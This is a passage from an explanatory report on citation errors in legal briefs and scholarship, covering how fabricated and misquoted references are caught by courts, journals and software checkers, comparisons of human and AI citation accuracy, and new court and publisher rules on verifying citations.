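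### Checks on legal briefs

Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to check a brief, since a bad citation helps their client. They also know the dispute and have to answer the cases cited against them, so they can catch misrepresented holdings as well as invented cases. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often point out fake citations, though judges sometimes find them first. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes two New York cases, *LeTennier* and *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.*, in which opposing counsel found the fake citations.

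Opposing lawyers also miss some fake citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the opposing lawyers learned of the fake citations only after the court ordered the side that cited them to explain them. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court urged lawyers to flag such errors more diligently, because the errors might otherwise go unnoticed and affect the outcome.

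Checking citations costs money, which a court may order the other side to pay. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 opinion that awarded a plaintiff's attorney fees for work on the defendant's citation errors. Barago also notes that lawyers who are warned about errors in their own filing don't always tell the court, so the lawyers who found the errors may have to report them.

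Law clerks, who help judges research and write, are often the last check. They can usually search commercial databases and read the full opinions, so they can catch any of the five types of legal citation error if they have time. But nobody argues against a judge's draft before it is published. Bloomberg Government reports that two federal judges have published faulty rulings after AI errors.

A check can find an error without revealing its cause. In *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group*, the court and the defence lawyers noticed that a brief had incorrect citations, quotations attributed to the wrong cases and cases that had been bad law for decades. The errors looked like a chatbot's. After months of investigation, the judge concluded that nobody had used generative AI and that a paralegal had been drafting the brief, according to Above the Law's *It's not an AI hallucination, it's lazy editing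 of a human paralegal* (2026).

### How many fabricated references get through

Zhao and colleagues measured two stages at which someone might stop a nonexistent reference. The first is moderation at arXiv, where moderators use screening software to help them reject unsuitable manuscripts. The researchers examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that, by August 2025, 2.2% of their references were nonexistent, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. They estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still got past moderation.

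Moderators don't set out to check reference lists, and they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. The 78.8% is therefore the miss rate of a general quality filter, and a deliberate check of references should catch more.

The second stage is journal publication. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there. Reviewers, editors, copy editors and the authors' own revisions had together removed about 15%, though some of those references may have disappeared only because the authors cut a paragraph. But the comparison leaves out rejected papers, so journals may stop more than 15% of the fabricated references they receive.

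These results give a *d* of about 0.15 for journal publication, where *d* is the share of errors that checking removes in the earlier formula *r*(1 − *d*). They don't measure *d* for authors' own checking, because authors have already done that by the time they post a preprint.

There is no matching estimate for misreported sources. The 8% rate of major quotation errors in medical journals was measured after all the checks, and nobody knows how many such errors the manuscripts had before checking.

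### Looking up references with software

A basic reference checker splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue, searches for the title in one or more databases, and flags the reference if it finds no close match. Xu and colleagues' program, CiteVerifier, first checks its record of earlier searches. It then searches DBLP, an index of computer science papers, followed by Google Scholar and the general web. If all of these searches fail, a language model re-reads the reference in case the software extracted the title incorrectly, and the search starts again.

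CiteVerifier tests whether a reference's title is at least 90% similar to a real one. Only 0.4% of the references in real papers failed, compared with about half of those that language models generated for the team running the test. A stricter threshold would catch more invented references whose titles resemble real ones, but it would also flag more real references that contain typing errors.

Newer checkers use a language model to judge the match. In *CiteCheck* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives each reference a score, and two cut-offs sort the scores into exact matches, minor errors and worse. The researchers chose the cut-offs using 190 references and tested them on another 792, so the tuning couldn't inflate the test results. *CiteAudit* (2026) divides the work among several AI agents, which separately extract, search for, compare and judge each reference. Rao and colleagues report that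 it was 97% accurate on generated test cases and 90% on real ones, which suggests that made-up errors are easier to catch than published ones.

Simply asking a chatbot whether a reference is valid works much less well. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Baidu's ERNIE did best with 56%, but only because it called 94 of the 100 invalid. The below-chance average suggests that the references were unusually misleading, perhaps because some were real ones that software had already flagged by mistake. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

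### Correcting references while an AI system writes

An AI system can also look up its citations before it shows its answer. Rao and colleagues turned their test for invented links into a small program called urlhealth and let three models use it while answering 435 questions written by experts. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

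The improvement is large, but these results slightly overstate it. A breakdown in the same paper puts GPT-5.1's dead and probably invented links at 2.4% instead of 0.6%. Depending on the model, urlhealth also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it or was slow to respond. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate.

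A model also has to act on the tool's results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried a similar fix for reference entries. Their program, clibib, takes an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) and fetches the publisher's record without using a language model. When models revised their entries against these records, the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of entries with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision made things worse in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the models had to search and revise in a single step.

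This test also favours clibib, because Rao and Callison-Burch used it to build part of the answer key. The tool returned a valid record for more than 95% of versions of papers in quantum computing and materials science, but for only 49% in medicine, partly because of paywalls.

Neither program tests whether the source supports the claim.

### Why support is harder to check

A program can check whether a cited work exists by comparing its title with a list of known works. The procedure is the same for every reference, which is how Zhao and colleagues could check 111 million of them. To check whether the work supports the claim it is cited for, a program needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall. It then has to find the relevant passage and decide whether the passage and the claim agree, even when they are worded differently.

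It can be difficult even to work out what a cited source is meant to support. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) points out that a sentence with a citation may combine several claims, describe the research from a different angle than the source does, or include information that the source was never meant to support. For example, a clinical trial cited for the invented sentence "The drug, now standard in Europe, halves the risk of relapse" may show the effect on relapse but never mention Europe. A checker that looks for the whole sentence could wrongly flag the citation. The paper proposes first rewriting the claim so that it contains only what the source should support, then searching for evidence.

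How much of the source the software is given strongly affects how many wrong citations it finds. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 55 of 220 wrong citations when Sarol and colleagues gave it the entire cited article, and 113 when they gave it only the five sentences that other software had picked as most relevant. Its overall accuracy was 69% both times, so in the second test it must also have flagged about 58 more correct citations as wrong.

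Models do better with narrower questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. Quotations are easier still to check, because a text search can confirm the exact words. Checking is much faster when an AI research assistant has to quote the passage behind each claim, although a person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

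### Finding planted errors in legal briefs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark that tests both whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Its 1,300 entries are 1,000 excerpts from old appellate briefs and 300 AI-written statements of holdings. They contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. The researchers set aside 390 of the entries for testing.

The researchers gave each model up to 30 steps per entry. At each step, the model could look up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of US court opinions), search the web, open an opinion or search its text. It kept a list of which citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. With these tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, up from 58.2% without them. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Opus 4.8 and had its own way of using tools.

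| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: nonexistent cases | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall: mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall: altered quotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall: misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall: wrong page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall: all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 missed fewer errors, but Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms. Which is better depends on whether missing an error is worse than spending time investigating a false alarm. Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but a lawyer who could be sanctioned for a missed error might well prefer GPT-5.

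Page numbers are hard to check mainly because free databases often omit them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A person with a Westlaw subscription could check most of these in seconds.

GPT-5 caught all the nonexistent cases, but the researchers made these citations by combining random numbers with court reporters that don't exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A model that knows the real reporters could reject them without searching. GPT-5 also caught all the mismatched names, which are a fairer test because AI systems often attach an invented name to a number that belongs to another case.

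Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test entries included 132 real citations that a lookup there couldn't find. Claude Code flagged 14 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87. GPT-5 correctly accepted *Walters v. Benedict College*, an unpublished 2006 decision that wasn't in CourtListener under the number given. A web search found a document from another federal court that cited it.

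Full briefs would probably be harder to check. The typical excerpt had only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Even on these excerpts, GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test entries, often after repeating a lookup that had already failed.

### False alarms when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are wrong, which is far more than in most real documents. Precision depends heavily on that share. If *q* is the share of citations that are wrong, *R* is recall and *f* is the number of false flags per correct citation, then

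precision = *Rq* / (*Rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

Liu and colleagues count flagged passages, and a single citation can produce more than one flag. Here *f* is therefore the number of false flags per correct citation, not the share of correct citations flagged. For every 1,000 citations in the benchmark, 246 are wrong and GPT-5 finds about 208 of them. At a precision of 40.8%, it must raise about 509 flags, of which 301 are false. Dividing those by the 754 correct citations gives an *f* of about 0.40.

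The table shows the results for other documents if recall and *f* stayed the same. The second row uses the share of case citations that GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched when drafting legal documents. The third uses 1%, within the range of slips that Liu and colleagues found in briefs from before AI.

| Per 1,000 citations | Wrong | Errors flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 246 | 208 | 301 | 41% |
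| Drafts by GPT-5.1 | 66 | 56 | 373 | 13% |
| Careful human briefs | 10 | 8 | 396 | 2% |

In careful briefs, then, 49 of every 50 flags from GPT-5 would be false. About 9% of Claude Code's flags would be right, but it would find only six of the ten errors. For half of GPT-5's flags to be right, it would have to raise fewer than one false flag per 100 correct citations, instead of 40.

The real false-alarm rate may differ, because *f* comes from one set of short excerpts. But the same thing happened in practice with a much more precise tool, CiteVerifier. Of the 2,530 references it flagged among Xu and colleagues' 2.2 million, only 739 (29%) were invalid. Another 1,301 were real papers that it failed to match, and 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. CiteVerifier wrongly flagged fewer than one valid reference in 1,000, but most of its flags were wrong because only about one reference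 in 3,000 was invalid.

The errors such a tool misses are much harder to count. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 references that CiteVerifier had passed and found none invalid. With a sample that size, up to 0.75% of the passed references could still be invalid. That would be about 16,000 references, more than 20 times the number of invalid references they found in the whole study.

A checker with low precision can still save work. In the third row of the table, investigating about 400 flags would find eight of the ten errors, while checking 400 citations at random would find about four. But a person who has just seen 40 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next flag without checking it.

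### Fake entries in the databases

Looking up a title can confirm that a paper exists, but only if the database doesn't list nonexistent papers. Google Scholar's entries for such papers have multiplied since 2024, according to Zhao and colleagues. The garbled AugMix title that Xu and colleagues traced has 220 citations there. An author who copies a wrong reference from Google Scholar may therefore not catch the error by checking it in the same database.

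Looking for the work itself is safer. Xu and colleagues checked a reference to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 computing conference, by going through the full proceedings, and confirmed that the paper wasn't there. This takes longer than a title search, and it can't establish whether internal reports or other documents that the public can't see exist.

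Legal databases have a similar problem. Judges who sanction lawyers for citing fake cases often list those cases in the order, so a later search for one may find it in a genuine court document. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases have chosen to represent these fake cases. The method that led GPT-5 to accept *Walters* could mislead it here too, unless it also read why the court had mentioned the case.

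A complete, free collection of court opinions would make this easier, because a checker who couldn't find a decision there could treat its absence as evidence that it doesn't exist. Canada comes close with CanLII, a free database of judgments from all its courts. One Canadian tribunal has said that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII doesn't allow AI agents to search it, according to Liu and colleagues, so for now a person has to check.

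## People and AI compared on the same tasks

In published work, people often misreport real sources but almost never invent them. The raw output of AI systems contains both kinds of error. The table shows the main rates side by side, but their denominators differ, so the rates in most rows can't be compared directly. An empty cell means there is no broad measurement.

| Error | Finished human work before 2023 | Raw AI output | Finished work since |
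|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Xu and colleagues: about 0.025% of references | Topaz and colleagues: 35% of responses, from memory. Rao and colleagues: 3% to 13% of web links, with search | Zhao and colleagues: 0.27% of references |
| Bibliographic error | Wager and Middleton: 38% of references (median study) | Rao and Callison-Burch: 49% of references, with search | |
| Quotation error | Baethge and Jergas: 16.9% of quotations (8.0% major) | Fan and colleagues: about 30% of claims, with search | |
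| Misquotation | Liu and colleagues: at least 0.1% of case citations | | |
| Retracted work | Cabanac and Weber-Boer: 0.008% of references (2005) | Labenbacher and colleagues: 2 to 8 of 15 retracted articles, used without warning | Cabanac and Weber-Boer: 0.046% of references (2024) |

Several of these figures need caveats. The 0.025% figure covers 2020 to 2024, which includes time after ChatGPT's release, and it includes garbled titles. The 35% figure is for models first released in 2026. The 30% figure is for the best models on a deliberately hard test, and it includes some claims with bad references. The misquotation rate is based on five altered quotations in about 4,200 case citations. Many of those citations probably had no quotation, so the rate per quotation would be higher.

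The fairest comparison is between the first and last columns, because both describe finished work. Fabricated references are roughly ten times as common in the last column, although the two rates come from different fields. The last column has no rate for quotation errors, so it is unknown whether published papers describe their sources more or less accurately than they did before AI arrived.

### Published work and first drafts

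Comparing people's published work with AI systems' unchecked answers flatters people by an unknown amount, because nobody has measured unedited human drafts well.

It is still possible to work out how good the checking would have to be for human drafts to contain as many errors as raw AI output. If *h* is the published human rate and *a* is the AI rate, checking would have to remove a share of errors equal to

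1 − *h*/*a*.

For fabricated references, that share is 99.93% when the comparison is with the 35% rate for models citing from memory, and 99.2% when it is with the lowest rate for web links. Journals removed far less, only about 15% of the nonexistent references in the preprints that Zhao and colleagues traced. Authors may remove more before they post a preprint, but it's hard to believe that scholars used to invent a third of their references and then delete nearly all of them. The bias favours people in this row, but it can't explain the gap.

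Checking could easily explain the gap for bibliographic errors. It would have to remove only 22% of the faulty references, and copy editors look for this kind of error. People's first drafts may well have as many wrong names and page numbers as the AI entries did.

Quotation errors are the hard case because checking would have to remove 44% of them, and authors would have to do most of that work, since reviewers and copy editors rarely open the sources. But the AI rate comes from difficult questions, which biases this comparison against AI. The published numbers don't show whether people or AI would do better under equal conditions.

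The last two rows have no AI rate usable in the formula. Checking probably lowers both human rates a little, since a colleague may catch a misquotation and a reference manager may flag a retracted paper. For retracted work, the test questions create a much larger bias against AI because they were built around retracted papers.

### Lawyers and legal research tools

Tests that give people and AI systems the same task avoid much of this trouble, since nobody edits either side's answers. The largest in law is *VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Vals AI collected 200 questions about US law from firms such as Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, which also supplied reference answers. Lawyers from one US firm had two weeks to answer the questions, using any tool except generative AI. Three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered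 the same questions in July 2025.

At least two lawyers or law librarians then graded each answer without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, "authoritativeness" for 40% and presentation for 10%. Authoritativeness covers whether the cited sources exist, are still good law and support the answer.

The lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products 74% to 78%. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) breaks the scores down. On accuracy, the lawyers got 71%, while ChatGPT and the average legal product both got 80%. On authoritativeness, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT got 70%. The lawyers scored lower than both, somewhere in the sixties judging by the weights.

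An answer could score low for authoritativeness without containing a wrong citation. To earn all three points, it had to cite the sources in the model answer. Real and relevant but weaker sources earned two points. An answer with some of the right sources earned one point if it also had a citation that didn't support it or a statement that lacked a citation. Vals AI doesn't report separate counts of invented and misread cases, so the table above can't include its results.

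Two of the sample questions show how much the scores varied with the question. One asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations. The lawyers gave a short answer citing a single court ruling that wasn't authoritative and scored 18%, while every AI product scored at least 80%. Another asked about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognized that this was about securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

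Vals AI thinks the lawyers generally lost marks for being brief. The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero than the AI products, which matters more to a client than the average score.

One set of figures doesn't add up. The AI products reportedly beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers won, they won by 9. That would put AI about 21 points ahead overall,

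(150 × 31 − 50 × 9) / 200 = 21,

but the reported lead is only 5 to 9 points. Perhaps the 31 points compare the lawyers with the best product on each question.

The choice of products probably favours AI as well. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and vLex did, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, two of the best-known legal research companies, never took part. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the participants. Still, graders who didn't know the source of an answer preferred the AI products' work on average, and the products took seconds or minutes per question, while the lawyers took about 23 minutes. The lawyers' unaided first answers are not a demanding standard for short research questions like these.

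### Scientists and literature reviews

Asai, He and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in science in *OpenScholar*. They tested their own AI system, also called OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers and writes answers that cite the passages it retrieves. Researchers at the University of Washington and the nonprofit Ai2 led the work. *Nature* accepted a version of the paper (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026), but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint.

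Twelve doctoral students and postdocs wrote answers to 108 literature questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. They could use search engines but no AI tools, and took nearly an hour per answer. Sixteen experts, most of them from the same group, compared these answers with AI-generated ones, though nobody judged answers to their own questions. They preferred OpenScholar's answers to the human ones 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it ran on a small eight-billion-parameter model. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without search 32% of the time.

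A separate program scored the citations. In this test, recall is the share of statements that have adequate supporting citations, and precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are needed there.

| Who wrote the answer | Papers cited per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 6.0 | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| OpenScholar, small model | 21.6 | 42.5% | 43.2% |
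| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 38.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o without search | 3.8 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Taken literally, the scores mean that more than half of the experts' citations were bad, which is hard to reconcile with the 16.9% in medical journals. Some of the gap could be because the experts' answers were drafts and the journal articles were published, but the scoring was also harsh. The program judged each sentence separately, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that a citation in the next sentence often supplied the missing support. It also checked the human answers against only the paragraphs that the writers had copied out as evidence. The scores are therefore better for ranking the writers than for estimating their error rates.

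On that ranking, the small model tied with the experts. The GPT-4o version cited somewhat less accurately than the experts, although the judges liked its answers best. Coverage mattered more to the judges than citations did: in a sample of 59 explanations for their choices, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. A test based on which answer experts prefer can therefore miss a difference in citation accuracy.

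The number of citations also matters. Although the small model and the experts have nearly equal precision, an answer from the model would have about 12 weak citations and an expert's answer about three, a difference that someone checking every citation would notice.

An older study, *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to measuring quotation errors by both people and AI. The researchers used an AI system called PaperQA2 to write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts then graded 375 shuffled statements from the two sets without knowing which set each came from.

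Of the statements that experts could grade, 13.5% of the AI system's and 24.9% of Wikipedia's had a citation that didn't support them. Another 3.5% of the AI system's and 13.6% of Wikipedia's had no citation. Counting only statements with citations, the error rates are 13.9% for the AI system and 28.8% for Wikipedia. Skarlinski and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand. Wikipedia had 26 statements that contradicted their sources, stretched them or had no support in them, and the AI system had 12. The counts were closer for errors where the right source was probably elsewhere in the article or the citation was too broad, with 16 for Wikipedia and 10 for the AI system.

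The usual bias is reversed here, in favor of the human-written articles. Anyone could correct the Wikipedia articles, while the AI articles were raw output, yet the AI system still made fewer errors. But Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, and articles about individual genes probably get little attention. Wikipedia's 28.8% error rate is well above the rates researchers find in medical journals, so these articles were a weaker human baseline than the work of a specialist writing for publication.

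The same study did test specialists, on multiple-choice questions whose answers each appeared in the body of a single paper. Nine people who had or were studying for a biology-related doctorate were given about a week and paid $3 to $12 per question. They got 67.7% of all questions right, and PaperQA2 got 66.0%. PaperQA2 declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions. Counting only answered questions, it was right 85.2% of the time and the people 73.8%. Higher accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer is useful in an assistant, but the comparison measured the accuracy of answers, not citations. FutureHouse, the nonprofit that built PaperQA2, ran the study with funding from Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

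### People working with AI

Most people who use an AI research assistant revise its answer before handing it in, so it also makes sense to compare people working with and without one. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 127 law students. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), the students completed six realistic assignments without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, vLex's legal research tool. Both tools improved work quality on four of the six assignments.

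AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students using Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers, had roughly the same hallucination rate as students without AI. Students using o1-preview analysed the problems in more depth but introduced new hallucinations. This fits the pattern in raw output, where search prevents most inventions. It also suggests that the students' own checking did not make up for o1-preview's lack of retrieval.

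Students may check less carefully than a lawyer who could face a fine, and both tools date from 2024. None of these comparisons used a system newer than July 2025. A newer study, *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eight researchers and eleven models the same task, but it measured which papers they cited rather than how accurately they cited them.

### A fairer test

A proper test would have three groups answer the same questions: professionals working alone, AI systems working alone, and professionals using AI. Each first draft would be checked in the same way, for the same number of hours, by someone who didn't know which group it came from. Graders would score the citations before and after the check. The scores would show the error rate in first drafts and the share of errors that checking removes, for each type of error and each group.

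A test that gives people and an AI system equal time should let the system use any time left over to check its own references. If people get an hour and the system finishes in two minutes, it should have the other 58 minutes for checking. Otherwise the test compares careful human work with hasty AI work, which is roughly what happens now.

Hiding who wrote an answer is also difficult, because AI answers tend to be longer and cite more. Skarlinski and colleagues handled this well by grading shuffled single statements instead of whole answers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, the people and the models saw the same 30 papers with invented author names and changed years, so familiar names could not guide their choices. This precaution would be useful in a test of whether a source supports a claim, but it would spoil a test of bibliographic errors. The study also shows the risk of relying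 on volunteers, who covered only 53 of the 120 prompts, with one person doing 41 of those.

Human and AI graders need to judge the same claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts picked their own claims to check and often chose different ones from the AI judge, which made their judgments hard to compare. A follow-up assigned claims to 15 researchers, who agreed with the AI judge 81% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, excluding one system whose claims had confused the experts. A judge that disagrees with experts on a fifth of citations cannot reliably distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 4%, so people would have to do much of the grading.

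They would need to grade a lot of citations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

citations. For major quotation errors at 8% and 4%, that is about 550. Errors cluster in the same answers, which could double it to 1,100. With three groups, two graders per citation and ten minutes for each judgement, the grading alone would take about 1,100 hours. This may be the main reason nobody has done it.

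Measuring rarer errors takes larger samples but less work per citation. Distinguishing a fabrication rate of 0.27% from one of 0.025% would take about 3,800 references per group, even without clustering. Software could look them all up, and people would only have to check the ones it couldn't find. To measure misquotation, the questions would have to ask for exact quotations, and to measure citations of retracted work, they would have to cover topics with many retracted papers.

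Someone other than the developers should set the questions and grading rules in advance and run the test. Vendors shouldn't be able to withdraw after seeing their scores.

Researchers could fill in part of the human side much more cheaply. Preprint servers hold many thousands of manuscripts from before ChatGPT, and journals later published many of them. Checking the same quotations in both versions of a few hundred papers would show how many quotation errors reviewers and editors used to catch. It would miss errors the authors fixed before posting, but some authors probably still have earlier drafts that could be checked.

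## Rules and standards for citation accuracy

Courts and publishers have tightened their citation rules since 2025. The rules apply to the people who sign or submit work, not to the AI systems that help write it, and none of those described below sets a permitted error rate. An AI research assistant needs a different kind of standard because it produces thousands of citations that nobody signs.

### Two California decisions

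In September 2025 the California Court of Appeal fined attorney Amir Mostafavi $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were false. A few of the cases he cited didn't exist, but he mostly misquoted real ones. For example, he quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision.

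Mostafavi told the court that he drafted the briefs himself, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI systems to look for errors. He then filed them without reading them again. The court said that no filing should contain a citation, whether from AI or any other source, that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified".

In December another division of the same court fined Fahim Farivar $7,500 in *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), struck his brief and gave him ten days to file a corrected one. Farivar denied using AI. He said he had read every case and given his staff a draft with paraphrases as placeholders, some of which had stayed in by accident. The court held him responsible either way. It found three kinds of false quotation: words from the cited decision recombined, paraphrases inside quotation marks, and statements that went beyond anything in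 the decision. Most didn't make the law look more favourable to his client, but the court worried that later decisions might rely on them.

Hensley (2026), in *California Appellate Courts Remind Practioners To Avoid Citing AI Hallucinations*, calls this a strict liability test, which is slightly too strong because the court still asked whether Farivar's violation was "unreasonable". The court decided it was, because leaving nonlawyers to find the quotations carried an inherent risk of error, much as relying on AI does. A lawyer who followed a careful process and made one mistake might avoid a fine.

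Hensley also advises lawyers to confess, on the grounds that candid lawyers paid less, but the four cases in the article don't really show this. Mostafavi admitted using AI and paid the most, while the lawyer in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* gave an explanation the court didn't believe and paid $1,750. The fine seems to depend more on the number of errors. In *People v. Alvarez*, the lawyer paid $1,500 for one invented case and two misrepresented ones. Candour may still help, since the court gave Farivar's refusal to accept responsibility as one reason for the amount of his fine.

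### New court rules

California wrote a version of the *Noland* duty into law on 30 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a responsible attorney must have "personally verified" every citation in a court filing. An earlier draft had "personally read and verified", but legislators cut "read and", according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. The cut matters because a lawyer can confirm that a case exists without reading it, but can hardly confirm what it decided. Lawyers must also tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document. They can avoid sanctions under this section by withdrawing or correcting a filing within 21 days of formal notice.

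Florida rejected compulsory disclosure of AI use in May 2026, when *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) replaced several local courts' disclosure rules with a single statewide rule. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Signers vouch for the grounds of a document only to the best of their knowledge, but that qualification does not apply to the citations. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

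The federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 the court can respond to violations by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, or affirming or dismissing the appeal. Mostafavi's method of checking one AI system's work with others would not satisfy this rule.

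Texas has proposed a narrower rule. The Supreme Court of Texas's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have people who sign court filings represent that their citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". An official comment excludes disputes about how to interpret or apply real authorities. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, but its list of *Rules Advisories* still showed only the preliminary approval in early September.

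A proposal from the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, would reach further than any of these. Its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* would have lawyers make sure that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", which covers ordinary quotation errors. A companion comment in its *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) would extend the duty to verify to authorities that lawyers cite to clients.

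California's existing conduct rule, which the court cited in *Shayan*, forbids lawyers to "knowingly misquote" a decision. The newer rules mostly apply regardless of what the lawyer knew, and this may change lawyers' habits more than any mention of AI in the rules.

### Publishers' rules

The preprint server arXiv threatens authors with a one-year ban for submitting unchecked LLM output, including hallucinated sources, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Alison Johnston's political economy journal won't let authors resubmit a manuscript if it contained a hallucinated citation, but Springer Nature has accepted some authors' explanation that a translation tool was to blame.

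These penalties are harsh but seldom applied to published papers. The Decoder reports that when Topaz and colleagues finished their audit of biomedical papers, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because clinical guidelines often rely on reviews. The team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review and screen papers they have already published.

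A scholar who cites a real paper for something it doesn't say runs even less risk. Sometimes the error goes uncorrected even when the cited authors complain.

### Whether fabrication deserves heavier penalties

Courts punish some misuse of real sources, as the fines for Mostafavi and Farivar show, but mainly when the words are plainly false. In scholarship, the penalties for inventing sources and misreading them differ more. An author can lose access to arXiv for a year over one invented reference, while an author who misreads ten real sources may face no penalty.

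Part of this gap is justified. Anyone can establish whether a case or paper exists, and the author could have done so in a minute or two. A ban or a fine should rest on facts that aren't in dispute, and whether a source supports a claim is often debatable, especially when the error is minor. Lawyers also need room to argue for a generous reading of a precedent, and the Texas comment protects that.

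Total harm is a weaker reason for treating fabrication as the more serious problem. Major quotation errors are about thirty times as common in biomedical papers as fabricated references by Zhao and colleagues' estimate of fabrication, and hundreds of times as common by Topaz and colleagues' lower count. Each fabrication would have to do that many times as much damage for the two problems to be equally serious. In *Noland* the court feared that hallucinated law would circulate until people believed it. That can happen, but the most famous fake case has not spread this way. After the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his opinion, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases. Both removed it within days, and by June 2026 only one other court had cited it, in a decision disciplining a lawyer, according to UNC Law Library. The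 Kansas judge's phrase "painstaking specificity", which misstated a real rule, did far more damage because other judges kept repeating it.

It makes sense to punish fabrication more heavily than other citation errors, but not to spend most of the checking effort on it. A standard for AI tools can give the other errors more attention, because testers only have to count how many citations in a sample fail, not prove that anyone was at fault. Graders will still disagree about individual citations, but if the same graders also judge human work under the same rules, their strictness will affect both the human and AI error rates.

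### Limits for each type of error

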